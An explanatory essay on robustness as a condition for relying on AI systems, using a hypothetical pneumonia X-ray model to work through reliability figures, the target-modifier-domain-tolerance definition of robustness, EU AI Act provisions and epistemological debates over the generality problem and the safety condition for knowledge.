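# Robustness as a criterion for relying on AI systems

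## What it means to rely on an AI system

Robustness is the degree to which a specified property of a system, usually its accuracy, stays stable when specified conditions change, such as the lighting in a photograph or the hospital that a scan comes from. Some philosophers and computer scientists make it a condition for relying on artificial intelligence, because a system can be right many times under favourable circumstances and start to fail once those circumstances change. They therefore want grounds beyond a good record for thinking that the system would continue to perform well. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) defends a strong version of this requirement, on which an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Defenders of computational reliabilism ask for less. They hold that outside signs of a system's reliability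 can justify its outputs, and they count robustness as one of several such signs.

A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A hospital is considering a machine-learning model (a program that learns from examples rather than following rules written by programmers) to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Staff test it on 1,000 images for which they already know the right answer. Most of the images come from fixed scanners in the radiology department, and the rest come from portable scanners that staff wheel to the beds of patients who cannot easily move.

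| Scanner | Images | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Portable | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| Both | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The supplier will presumably advertise the 95%. What does that figure entitle the hospital to believe?

### Reliance and trust

To rely on a system is to act on its output, or to let the system act, without checking each case independently. A hospital relies on a model if its doctors start antibiotics based on the model's answer, but hardly does so if a radiologist examines every image first and glances at the answer afterwards. Reliance does not require certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on something means planning on its happening, and a person can plan on something while doubting it.

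Most philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley puts it. Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people react to failure, since someone who trusted can feel betrayed but someone who merely relied can only be disappointed. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of a car that will not start on a cold morning. The owner relied on the car, but it would be odd to demand an apology from it.

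Philosophers disagree about what trust involves beyond reliance. Baier thought it was goodwill towards the person who trusts. Critics answer that people trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin proposed instead that trustworthy people have their own interest in keeping the relationship going, and Hawley proposed that they keep their commitments.

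Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, think an AI system could not have the extra factor. They understand trusting someone as expecting that person to do the right thing for the right reasons, and present systems do not recognise reasons at all. They want designers to aim for reliability and to tell users how reliable a system is. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think an AI system could have the extra factor. They argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions, just as a washing machine can malfunction because it has a function. On their account, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, which requires no psychology. They also argue that the designer's plan does not settle what the obligations are, because a cancer detector whose design left it unable to recognise ordinary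 tumours would follow its plan perfectly and still not be trustworthy.

The hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute. On nearly all these accounts, trust includes reliance, so the hospital has to decide whether to rely on the model either way. Whether the model is capable of goodwill also has no bearing on whether it has labelled an image correctly. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) similarly argues that when people treat AI systems as tools, what matters is their reliability, as with a calculator.

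Researchers who study how people use AI distinguish the two differently, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and the two do not always match. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how far people relied on an AI system but not how far they trusted it. Someone may also have to rely on a system they distrust (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). A doctor on a night shift with no radiologist in the building might be in that position. A survey of how staff feel about the pneumonia model would therefore not settle whether they should act on its answers.

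We should establish that a system is reliable before relying on it, but even then there can be other reasons not to rely on it. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that, according to its developers, identified criminals from facial features with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were correct, a judge who sentenced people based on the curve of their mouths would violate their rights.

### Success under stated conditions

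Reliability, as a rate, is how often a system succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions. People tend to leave out the conditions when they quote the rate, but engineers include them. The definition that NIST, the US standards agency, adopts from the International Organization for Standardization includes both a time interval and "given conditions". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any reliability claim to have a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

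The hospital counts any wrong answer as a failure, whether it is a missed pneumonia or a false alarm. Its evidence is the model's results on the 1,000 test images, and the conditions include the nine-to-one mix of scanners, which is easy to overlook. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the success rate on test images is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further images from the same source, provided that nobody used the test images to build or choose the model. So the hospital can expect about 95 right answers in 100 if its future images resemble the test images, including in their mix of scanners. If it uses the model on a ward where half the images come from portable scanners, and the accuracy for each type of scanner stays the same, the expected accuracy is 83%, halfway between 98% and 68%, even though the model is unchanged. For a patient whose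 image is known to come from a portable scanner, 68% is a better guide than either average.

Two systems with the same overall success rate can also fail in very different patterns. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. They run each task several times, score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 out of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while another succeeds four times in five on every task. Both succeed 80% of the time, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.36. Users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks not to give it. Something similar is true of the pneumonia model, since 32 of its 50 errors fall on a tenth of the images.

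A model can have a high accuracy rate without any ability to do its task. Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that never reported the disease would be right about 98% of patients.

### Being right by luck

Bertrand Russell described a different way of being right without deserving much credit. In a 1948 passage quoted in OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, just when it happens to show the correct time. He acquires a true belief, but he "cannot be said to have knowledge". His reasoning is reasonable, since clocks are usually right and he has no cause to doubt this one. But if he had looked ten minutes later, he would have formed the same belief about the time and been wrong.

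A test on 1,000 images is stronger evidence than one glance at a clock, and it rules out one kind of luck, since nobody gets 950 of 1,000 answers right by tossing a coin. But a model can also succeed repeatedly because of some feature of the test that has little to do with the disease. Vandenburgh's main example, which follows work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a model for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took images of infected patients from one public collection and images of uninfected patients from another. The collections differed in incidental ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and the model's answers came to depend partly on those differences. It did very well in testing because the test images had the same differences. Vandenburgh notes that the parallel with Russell is imperfect, because reading a clock is a good method that the man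 applied in an unlucky place, whereas the X-ray model's method itself depended on luck.

To see what went wrong in both cases, one has to consider situations that did not occur. "The clock showed the right time when he looked" is a claim about what happened, while "It would have been wrong ten minutes later" is a modal claim, meaning a claim about what would or could happen. A claim about a test score is of the first kind and a claim about robustness is of the second, though test scores can be evidence for robustness. The word "reliable" causes confusion because its usage varies. Dorsch and Deroy, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, call a process reliable only if it would also succeed in relevant situations that are not actual, so a good record alone never makes a system reliable in their sense. If "reliability" means only the success rate, whether a system with a high rate is robust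 is a separate question.

Only nearby situations, those similar enough to the actual one to matter, bear on the judgement. If the fixed scanner is busy and a nurse brings the portable one to the same patient on the same afternoon, that situation is nearby. The pneumonia model would presumably give a worthless answer if someone fed it a photograph of a bicycle, but that situation is too remote to concern a sensible buyer. Philosophers often speak of "nearby possible worlds", where a possible world can simply be a way things could have gone. The idea also underlies the safety condition in the theory of knowledge, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. "Safety" in this sense does not refer to freedom from harm.

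The hospital's table only partly shows what would have happened with the portable scanner. The 68% comes from other patients, and people who need a bedside scan are often sicker than people who can walk to radiology, so their images might be harder to classify on either machine. Some of the 30-point gap may be due to the patients rather than the scanners. To support the claim that the answer for this patient would have been wrong with the portable scanner, the hospital would want something closer to images of the same people from both machines.

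### Opacity and explanation

Someone who suspects that a clock has stopped can watch the minute hand for a while or open the case. Similarly, someone who doubts an AI system can test it further or examine how it works inside. Looking inside is harder with a machine-learning model than with a clock. This difficulty is usually called opacity, meaning that people do not know everything that matters about how the system reaches its outputs.

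The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. Which steps those are can depend on the person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a line that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

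On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so the same model may be less opaque to its engineers than to a ward doctor. The definition is also strict, since failing to know one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. Many useful things will therefore be opaque to somebody, and Humphreys mentions an old debate about whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between input and output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, discusses today's language models and adds the practical requirement that whoever is responsible for a decision must be able to survey the steps in time. An analysis that took six months would not help with a patient who needs treatment tonight.

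Deep neural networks, the usual technology for a task like the hospital's, seem opaque in the essential sense. Durán and Pozzi argue that no person or group could halt one midway and take in its whole state, or work out its next step. People can still have partial knowledge of such a system, and Durán and Pozzi borrow three kinds from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. One can know how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, or how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. For example, an engineer who wrote every line of the pneumonia model's code may not know which features of an image its answers depend on.

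"Explaining" a system can mean accounting for one output or for the system's behaviour in general. A method called LIME explains single outputs. In an example from Durán and Pozzi, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For an X-ray, the explanation might be a highlighted patch of lung. That could help a doctor judge one answer, but it would not show how the model behaves on portable images in general. The hospital would need an account of the whole system for that, which might show that the model's answers depend heavily on fine detail that portable scanners tend to blur. Staff could then make a reasoned guess about how the model would perform with a scanner that was not in the test.

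## Stating what must stay stable and under which changes

Suppose the supplier assures the hospital that its pneumonia model is robust. The hospital can't check this, because the supplier has not said which property of the model will stay stable, what may change around it and by how much, or how much worse the property could get before the assurance counts as false. One doctor might take the assurance to mean that the model can handle blurred images, while another takes it to mean that the model can withstand hackers.

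Freiesleben and Grote (2023), whose account Grote and colleagues summarise, name each of these blanks. The target is the property that should stay stable, the modifier is the thing that changes, the domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is the loss that people are willing to accept. Freiesleben and Grote wanted a common vocabulary because machine-learning researchers tended to study one kind of change at a time or to leave "robustness" undefined. The word doesn't appear in the index of any of the three influential textbooks they checked.

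### Filling in the blanks

The target is most often the system's performance in use, but it can also be a single prediction or the explanation that accompanies it. The choice of target can determine whether a claim of robustness is true. Suppose the hospital starts to take more portable images, of patients in bed, and the model does as well on each type of image as it did in the test. Its overall accuracy falls, but its accuracy on portable images stays at 68%. The supplier could truthfully call that 68% stable, even though the model is wrong on 32% of portable images.

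Some changes should alter a model's output. If a patient's pneumonia clears up, for example, the model's answer should change. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers altered the weights of diagnostic markers to see how the predictions responded. They wanted the predictions to depend on medically meaningful information, so it would have been a bad sign if the predictions had not changed at all.

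The modifier can be anything that comes before the target in the process of building and using the system, such as the number of training images, a setting of the training algorithm, or the images the model receives in the hospital. It has to come first because a later change could not affect the target. It also has to be something that can make a difference to the target. For example, a model that never receives patients' names is only trivially robust to changes in those names.

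No model does well under every possible change, so a claim of robustness is false or incomplete unless it specifies a domain, meaning the changes it covers. Grote and colleagues would set the domain by what people can reasonably expect in the context, and the tolerance, meaning the acceptable loss of accuracy, by how serious errors are. A hospital should therefore accept a smaller loss than a university that filters out emails from fraudulent journals.

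Freiesleben and Grote also put the definition into symbols. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance, and d for a measure of the distance between two values of the target. Then T is robust to M if

d(T, T given do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The expression "do(M = m)" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer. To measure the degree of robustness, one can find how far the domain can widen, or how small the tolerance can be, before the answer becomes no. The choice of d also matters. If d is the plain difference between two accuracies, a large improvement violates robustness just as a large loss does, and a hospital would presumably want to count only losses.

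### The share of portable scans

The hospital can now write a claim of its own. The target is overall accuracy, which was 95% in the test, and the modifier is the share of images that come from portable scanners, which was 10%. Call this share s. If the model stays right about 98% of fixed images and 68% of portable ones, its overall accuracy is

0.98(1 − s) + 0.68s = 0.98 − 0.30s.

Every additional 10 points of portable scans therefore cost 3 points of accuracy.

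| Share of portable scans | Accuracy | Change from the test | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98% | +3 points | 20 |
| 10% | 95% | none | 50 |
| 20% | 92% | −3 points | 80 |
| 30% | 89% | −6 points | 110 |
| 40% | 86% | −9 points | 140 |
| 100% | 68% | −27 points | 320 |

Suppose the hospital will tolerate a loss of 5 points, so accuracy must not fall below 90%. Accuracy reaches 90% when s is 0.08 divided by 0.30, or about 27%. The supplier's vague assurance then becomes the testable claim that overall accuracy will stay within 5 points of 95% as long as portable scans make up no more than about 27% of all scans. If the hospital expects the share to reach 40%, the model is not robust enough for its purposes. With a tolerance of 2 points the limit would be about 17%, and with a tolerance of 10 points it would be about 43%.

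The hospital's choice of performance metric also affects how robust the model looks. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 86% nearly triples the number of wrong answers, though the drop may sound small. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) warn in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model may appear more robust under some accuracy metrics than others, and compare this to the way developers can pick a flattering measure of fairness.

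### Interventions that nobody carries out

Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a causal concept. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, which explains causes in terms of what would happen if someone manipulated them, whether or not anyone does. The hospital's claim about a 27% share can be true even if the share never moves from 10%, because the claim is about what accuracy would be if the share did move.

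Freiesleben and Grote argue that people who test models are experimenting on physical things, because the models run on physical machines. This is their reply to the ​objection one could raise that a trained model is just a mathematical function, whose output depends on its input without being caused by it. They add that where the relation is purely mathematical, a causal description is more than one needs but does no harm.

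The hospital example gives a better reason to insist on causation. "The share of portable scans rises to 40%" could describe two different events. The fixed scanner might break down, so staff use the portable one for patients who could have walked to radiology. Or the hospital might admit more patients who are too ill to move. If the portable scanner's images cause the whole 30-point gap, accuracy falls to 86% in both cases. If the gap instead comes entirely from bedside patients being sicker, accuracy still falls to 86% with the new admissions, but it stays at 95% after the breakdown because the patients are the same as before.

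So the formula 0.98 − 0.30s is safe to use only for changes that leave the accuracy for each type of scanner the same. To fill in the modifier properly, the hospital has to name the intervention, not just give a percentage.

### Four sources of failure

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish four phenomena that undermine robustness. Natural shifts come from changes in background conditions. When the virus behind Covid-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value, so a model that had learned to diagnose the disease from the symptoms of 2020 would have become less accurate. Using a system can also change the conditions it works under. If a bank scores loan applicants with a model, some applicants will learn to make small transactions that raise their scores, and the scores will then predict repayment less accurately.

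Shortcuts are features, such as clinicians' notes in the margins of X-rays, that predict the right answer in the training data but not in other settings. Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a system fail. An attacker can get a model to confidently label a picture of a mole as a malignant tumour by adding noise too faint for people to see.

These categories overlap, because a shortcut is something a model has learned and does no damage until something else changes. The Covid-19 model that relied on the space above patients' shoulders did very well on images from the same two collections, and its failure elsewhere involved both a shortcut and a shift. A list of modifiers would therefore include shifts and deliberate alterations, while shortcuts help explain why a model is sensitive to them.

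The categories are still useful as a checklist. Freiesleben and Grote suggest asking whether conditions in use resemble those in training, whether they change over time, whether anyone has a reason to game the system, and whether the system itself affects those conditions. The hospital's model could increase the share of portable scans if doctors order more of them because it reads them so quickly. The hospital might overlook this if it assumes that the share depends only on how ill its patients are. The usual remedy for such a shift is to retrain the model on the new data, though the retrained model may change people's behaviour again.

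### Generalization, extrapolation and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote consider whether robustness is another name for any of three concepts that statisticians already use, and conclude that it is not. If it were, the four blanks would be unnecessary.

In the standard sense, a model generalizes if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Freiesleben and Grote object that this describes a static environment, whereas robustness concerns changes in the environment. The hospital's figures support this objection, since the 95% holds only for the test's mix of scanners.

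Freiesleben and Grote also maintain that generalization is necessary for robustness, but this does not follow from their definition. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is robust by definition, because no change in the data can affect its output. Such a classifier may be useless from the start. Freiesleben and Grote are more convincing when they say that there is little point in analysing the robustness of a model that performs badly under its original conditions.

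Carvalho and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop measuring robustness by accuracy on altered data. In their example, a classifier that always answers "no" when asked whether someone has a condition can have any accuracy from 100% to 0%, depending on how many people have the condition, although its behaviour never changes. They propose a measure called posterior agreement, which compares a model's predictions, and its confidence in them, on a test set and on a shifted version of it. Models score higher when their predictions agree across the two sets, and the measure does not require the right answers.

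That last feature would appeal to a hospital that has many images and few confirmed diagnoses. But the measure gives a perfect score to a model that never reports pneumonia, so the hospital can't use it alone to decide whether to rely on a model. In terms of the four blanks, Carvalho and colleagues chose the model's predictions as the target, while the hospital's target is the model's accuracy. Both are legitimate targets, and anyone who reports a robustness score should say which one it uses.

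Some researchers use "generalization" more broadly, to include success on data from a different source. Freiesleben and Grote object that this use doesn't specify which source the data come from or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. But a claim about generalization can include those details, so the objection doesn't show that the concepts differ. For example, the claim that the model generalizes to wards with up to 27% portable scans, with a loss of at most 5 points, would be the same as the hospital's robustness claim. Their stronger argument is that robustness can have other targets, such as explanations, which we don't naturally describe as generalizing.

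Extrapolation means making predictions about data outside the region the training data cover. Freiesleben and Grote argue that extrapolation assumes a constant relationship between inputs and right answers, while robustness can also concern cases where that relationship changes, as it did with the symptoms of Covid-19. So extrapolation is at most one part of robustness. They concede that there is no agreed way to draw the boundary of the region, which makes the comparison somewhat imprecise. The portable scans are a clearer example. If the training data included plenty of images from both scanners, a rise in the portable share would not introduce any new kind of image, so the model would lose accuracy without extrapolating.

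Of the three concepts, uncertainty is the closest to robustness. Quantifying uncertainty involves weighting each possible situation by its probability, whereas a robustness claim has to hold in every situation in the domain, including the worst. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that the portable share will stay at 10% and a 10% chance that it will rise to 40%. The model's expected accuracy is then 94.1%, less than a point below the test result. But the model is not robust over a domain that includes the 40% share, because accuracy there falls by 9 points and the hospital will tolerate a drop of only 5.

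Robustness still involves probability, however, because if the domain depends on what people can reasonably expect, somebody has to judge which situations are likely enough to include. A failure in a situation just likely enough to include can then refute the claim of robustness, while a failure in a slightly less likely one does not count. Freiesleben and Grote's practical reason for keeping both concepts is more persuasive. People often lack the information to assign probabilities to the conditions a system will meet, but they can still ask whether it would cope with a particular list of them. For a single prediction, an estimate of uncertainty may be more useful, because a doctor can use it to decide when to give the model's answer little weight.

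### What official definitions leave open

In its AI risk management framework, NIST treats "robustness or generalizability" as one thing, whereas Freiesleben and Grote distinguish the two. It takes its definition from an international standard, which calls a system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance" when circumstances vary. This roughly specifies the target, though one still has to choose a measure of performance. The definition allows any modifier and any domain, and it includes no tolerance. Taken literally, "maintain" would rule out any loss, and the hospital's model would fail as soon as the share of portable scans passed 10%.

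Elsewhere in the framework, NIST asks people who report accuracy to describe their test methods and to use test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. It also mentions the option of reporting results separately for different segments of the data. A supplier who followed this advice might publish the separate results for fixed and portable scanners, which a buyer could use to work out the effect of a different mix of scanners.

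The joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) are more specific about the size of the changes. An ISO/IEC draft on neural networks refers to an earlier standard that uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to show that a system maintains its performance under "locally varying conditions". "Locally" limits this to small changes, though users still have to decide which changes to consider and how small they must be. A move from 10% to 40% portable scans is hardly small, so such a proof might be of limited use to the hospital. The draft also cites a quality standard that treats robustness as part of reliability, so "reliable" in a supplier's documents may mean more than a success rate.

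These standards are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law. Its robustness provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Such systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define robustness, but it comes closest when it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

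That requirement names a very broad modifier but excludes deliberate attacks, which Article 15 deals with under cybersecurity. Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, count resistance to adversarial inputs as a kind of robustness. Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's first draft of the Act, since the ethics guidelines it builds on had included resilience to attack under "technical robustness". A supplier who declares that a model meets the Act's robustness standard has therefore promised nothing about adversarial inputs, and the buyer has to look for that promise under cybersecurity.

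The Act is least specific about tolerance. An "appropriate" level seems less demanding than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues read the stricter phrase as explaining the looser one, but they note that the Act elsewhere accepts some remaining risk and takes account of a system's purpose and the state of the art. The Act gives no figure like the hospital's 5 points, and it does not explain what performing "consistently" means. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time might count, but a model that was right about exactly 68% of images every month would have no variance.

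The AI Act leaves the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to define much of the domain. Article 13, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness the provider has tested, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect them. A supplier who knew about the 68% would presumably have to disclose it. Leaving this to the provider seems sensible, because different changes matter for chest X-rays and loan applications. Article 26 also requires the hospital, to the extent that it controls the input data, to make sure the data are sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

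The Act also affects the choice of target, because Article 15 regulates whole systems and allows providers to achieve robustness through backup plans. The supplier could leave the pneumonia model unchanged and add a rule that sends every portable image to a radiologist. The combined accuracy of the model and the radiologist would then have to stay stable.

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as education and employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to the pneumonia model. The amendments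 did not change Article 15's wording on robustness.

The gaps in that wording contributed to the delay. The Act depends on technical standards to turn words like "appropriate" into something a company can measure. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to produce them by 30 April 2025. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise describes them as a major difficulty in putting the Act into practice.

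Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the supplier lawfully sells one copy of the pneumonia model before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A design change is an odd trigger for a rule about robustness, because the hospital's model would fall from 95% to 86% without one if portable scans rose from 10% to 40% of the total.

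## Deciding which possible situations count

Freiesleben and Grote suggest setting the domain by what people can reasonably expect, but that still leaves the hospital with a lot to decide. It can reasonably expect more portable scans and the occasional patient who moves. It is less clear whether it should also expect an outbreak of a disease that looks like pneumonia on an X-ray, or an attack by a hacker. A model can pass on a short list of possibilities and fail on a longer one, so whoever draws up the list largely decides whether the model passes. Philosophers have argued about such lists since the 1970s, mostly using examples about clocks, barns and trees, and the same difficulties arise for AI systems.

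### One answer, many processes

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces it to Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". Goldman noticed that the ways of forming beliefs we criticise, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly don't. The view seems well suited to machine learning because a doctor who believes whatever the pneumonia model reports is using a process with a measured success rate.

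We still have to decide which success rate counts. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes it is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate of their own. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to many types, including visual processes, daytime processes, and processes of judging trees by the shape of their leaves. Because she is looking through a window pane, they also belong to the type "identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction", which is usually a poor way to identify trees.

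The hospital also faces this problem, which is called the generality problem. Suppose the model reports pneumonia on a portable scan. The report belongs to a type with a 95% success rate if we classify it as an answer from this model, but 68% if we classify it as an answer on a portable image. If we keep narrowing the type, we end up with "this model's answer on this image", which has an unhelpful success rate of either 100% or 0%.

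Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They set three conditions for one. It must be a general rule, since picking a type case by case lets people choose whichever gives the verdict they already favour. Its verdicts must be defensible. And it must not covertly apply some other standard, for example by sorting all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They argue that everyday categories are too broad. From a hasty glance, Smith can tell that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't single out one type, because the same event in the brain is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process.

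The hospital can still choose a figure for its decision by using the narrowest type for which it has both the label and enough test results. For a portable image, that figure is the 68%. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't solve the problem for process reliabilism as a theory of justification. If a clerk lost the labels, the doctor would have to use the 95% instead, and it would be odd if losing information made the model's answer better justified.

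After fixing the type of process, someone still has to choose which situations its success rate should cover. Conee and Feldman borrow William Alston's answer that a reliable process would yield mostly truths over a wide range of the situations "we typically encounter". For the pneumonia model, those situations might be this hospital's portable images this year, or every hospital's over the next ten years.

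### A local range of similar inputs

Grote and colleagues discuss the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's 2023 proposal about this second choice. Buijsman observes that almost any image classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, because most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static and a typical classifier will label static anyway. If those inputs counted, nobody could form a justified belief by using a classifier, which seems too harsh. So Buijsman would measure reliability over a local range of plausible inputs similar to the actual one.

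Buijsman also restricts the range of situations by content. If the model has reported pneumonia, its performance matters only in situations where it reports pneumonia or should have. The hospital's 68% combines missed cases and false alarms, so staff would have to count the two separately before applying this test.

The range of possible situations can't be too small. A child who adds whenever a teacher asks for multiplication will get 2 × 2 right, so the method is perfect over a range that contains only that problem. It fails once the range includes 2 × 3 and 3 × 3. Grote and colleagues explain that the range must be large enough to ensure that the connection between the input and the right output is no accident, but nobody has a rule for how large that is.

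A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the measure of similarity. If images count as similar when they come from the same kind of scanner, the range for a portable image includes only portable images, and the success rate is 68%. If they count as similar when they show similar lungs, the range also includes images from fixed scanners, and the rate may be higher. The hospital still has to make a choice, now between measures of similarity instead of types of process. This is some progress, because people can debate the merits of a measure without first looking at which answers were right.

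### Safety and sensitivity

Many philosophers think that knowledge requires more than justification and truth, because of cases like the stopped clock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares several versions of the idea that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

On Ernest Sosa's version, if a person were to believe p, then p would be true. Timothy Williamson requires that there be no similar case in which the person is wrong. Both tolerate no error in any close situation. Duncan Pritchard's version is more lenient. It requires the belief to stay true in all the very close situations where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

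Robert Nozick had earlier proposed a different condition, called sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe p by the method that S actually used. Write B(p) for "S believes p" and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Then, leaving out the method, we have

Safety: B(p) □→ p

Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

These two claims are not equivalent. "If A then B" normally means the same as "if not B then not A", but this fails for statements about what would have happened. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Olga would still have gone to a party if Boris had gone. If the equivalence held, Boris would have stayed away if Olga had, but in the example he would have gone.

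One of Goldman's cases shows how a belief can be sensitive without being safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. In the closest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, because she would not have believed that her temperature was 38°C if it weren't. But in another close situation, nobody distracts her and she believes a false reading, so her original belief is unsafe.

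A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a doctor believes that nobody has forged the X-ray on the screen. The belief is not sensitive, because the doctor would still hold it if someone had forged the X-ray skilfully. But if forgery is a remote possibility at this hospital, the belief is safe. The doctor presumably does know that the X-ray is genuine, and cases like this are one reason safety became the more popular condition. Nozick had to accept that someone can know an ordinary fact without knowing an obvious consequence of it. On his view, the doctor could know that the image shows this patient's lungs without knowing that it isn't a forgery showing someone else's.

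Safety would be of little use to a hospital that wanted to find out whether its doctors know something, because applying the test already requires an opinion on the matter. Closeness depends on the belief, the time, the person and the method, and "the same method" can be broad or narrow, so the generality problem returns. Williamson acknowledges this. He also thinks that whether a case counts as close depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, and he warns that anyone who applied safety without reference to knowledge would "very likely get it wrong".

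### Requiring knowledge

Vandenburgh nonetheless bases the case for robustness on safety, the condition that one could not easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh argues, roughly, that to trust an algorithm is to treat its output as enough for belief, so that one stops inquiring and acts. On this view, such trust is appropriate only if one knows the output is correct, and knowledge requires safety. Users must therefore be in a position to know, which a high success rate does not guarantee.

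Vandenburgh supports the second step with a well-known hypothetical lawsuit. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that blamed Blue Bus in every such case would be right about 80% of the time. Yet most people think the court should not hold the company liable on this evidence, and that someone should look for a witness. In Vandenburgh's view, this is because the court doesn't know that Blue Bus was responsible. The market share would have been the same if another company's bus had caused the crash.

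Goldman's fake-barn example raises a separate issue, which is where a belief is formed. A man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is good, but he could easily have looked at a fake one, so his belief is unsafe, and Vandenburgh concludes that he doesn't know it is a barn. If that is right, a model that works well in general can fail to give its users knowledge in a particular hospital, even when its answer is correct.

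Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* cites experimental evidence that many people think the driver in the barn case does know. The verdict also seems to depend on small details, such as whether the driver could have reached any of the fakes.

In the same paper, Vandenburgh accepts that ordinary safety sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose someone stole your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and you conclude that it was Jake only because men commit nine in ten phone thefts. If Barbara is so rich that stealing has never occurred to her, there is no nearby situation in which she did it, so your belief is safe, but you still don't know that Jake is the thief. Bogardus argues in *Knowledge Under Threat* that a belief can also be unsafe and still count as knowledge. In Vandenburgh's retelling of the case, someone reads the time from an atomic clock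 that is working perfectly, although a nearby isotope could have decayed at any moment and stopped it. The person still seems to know the time.

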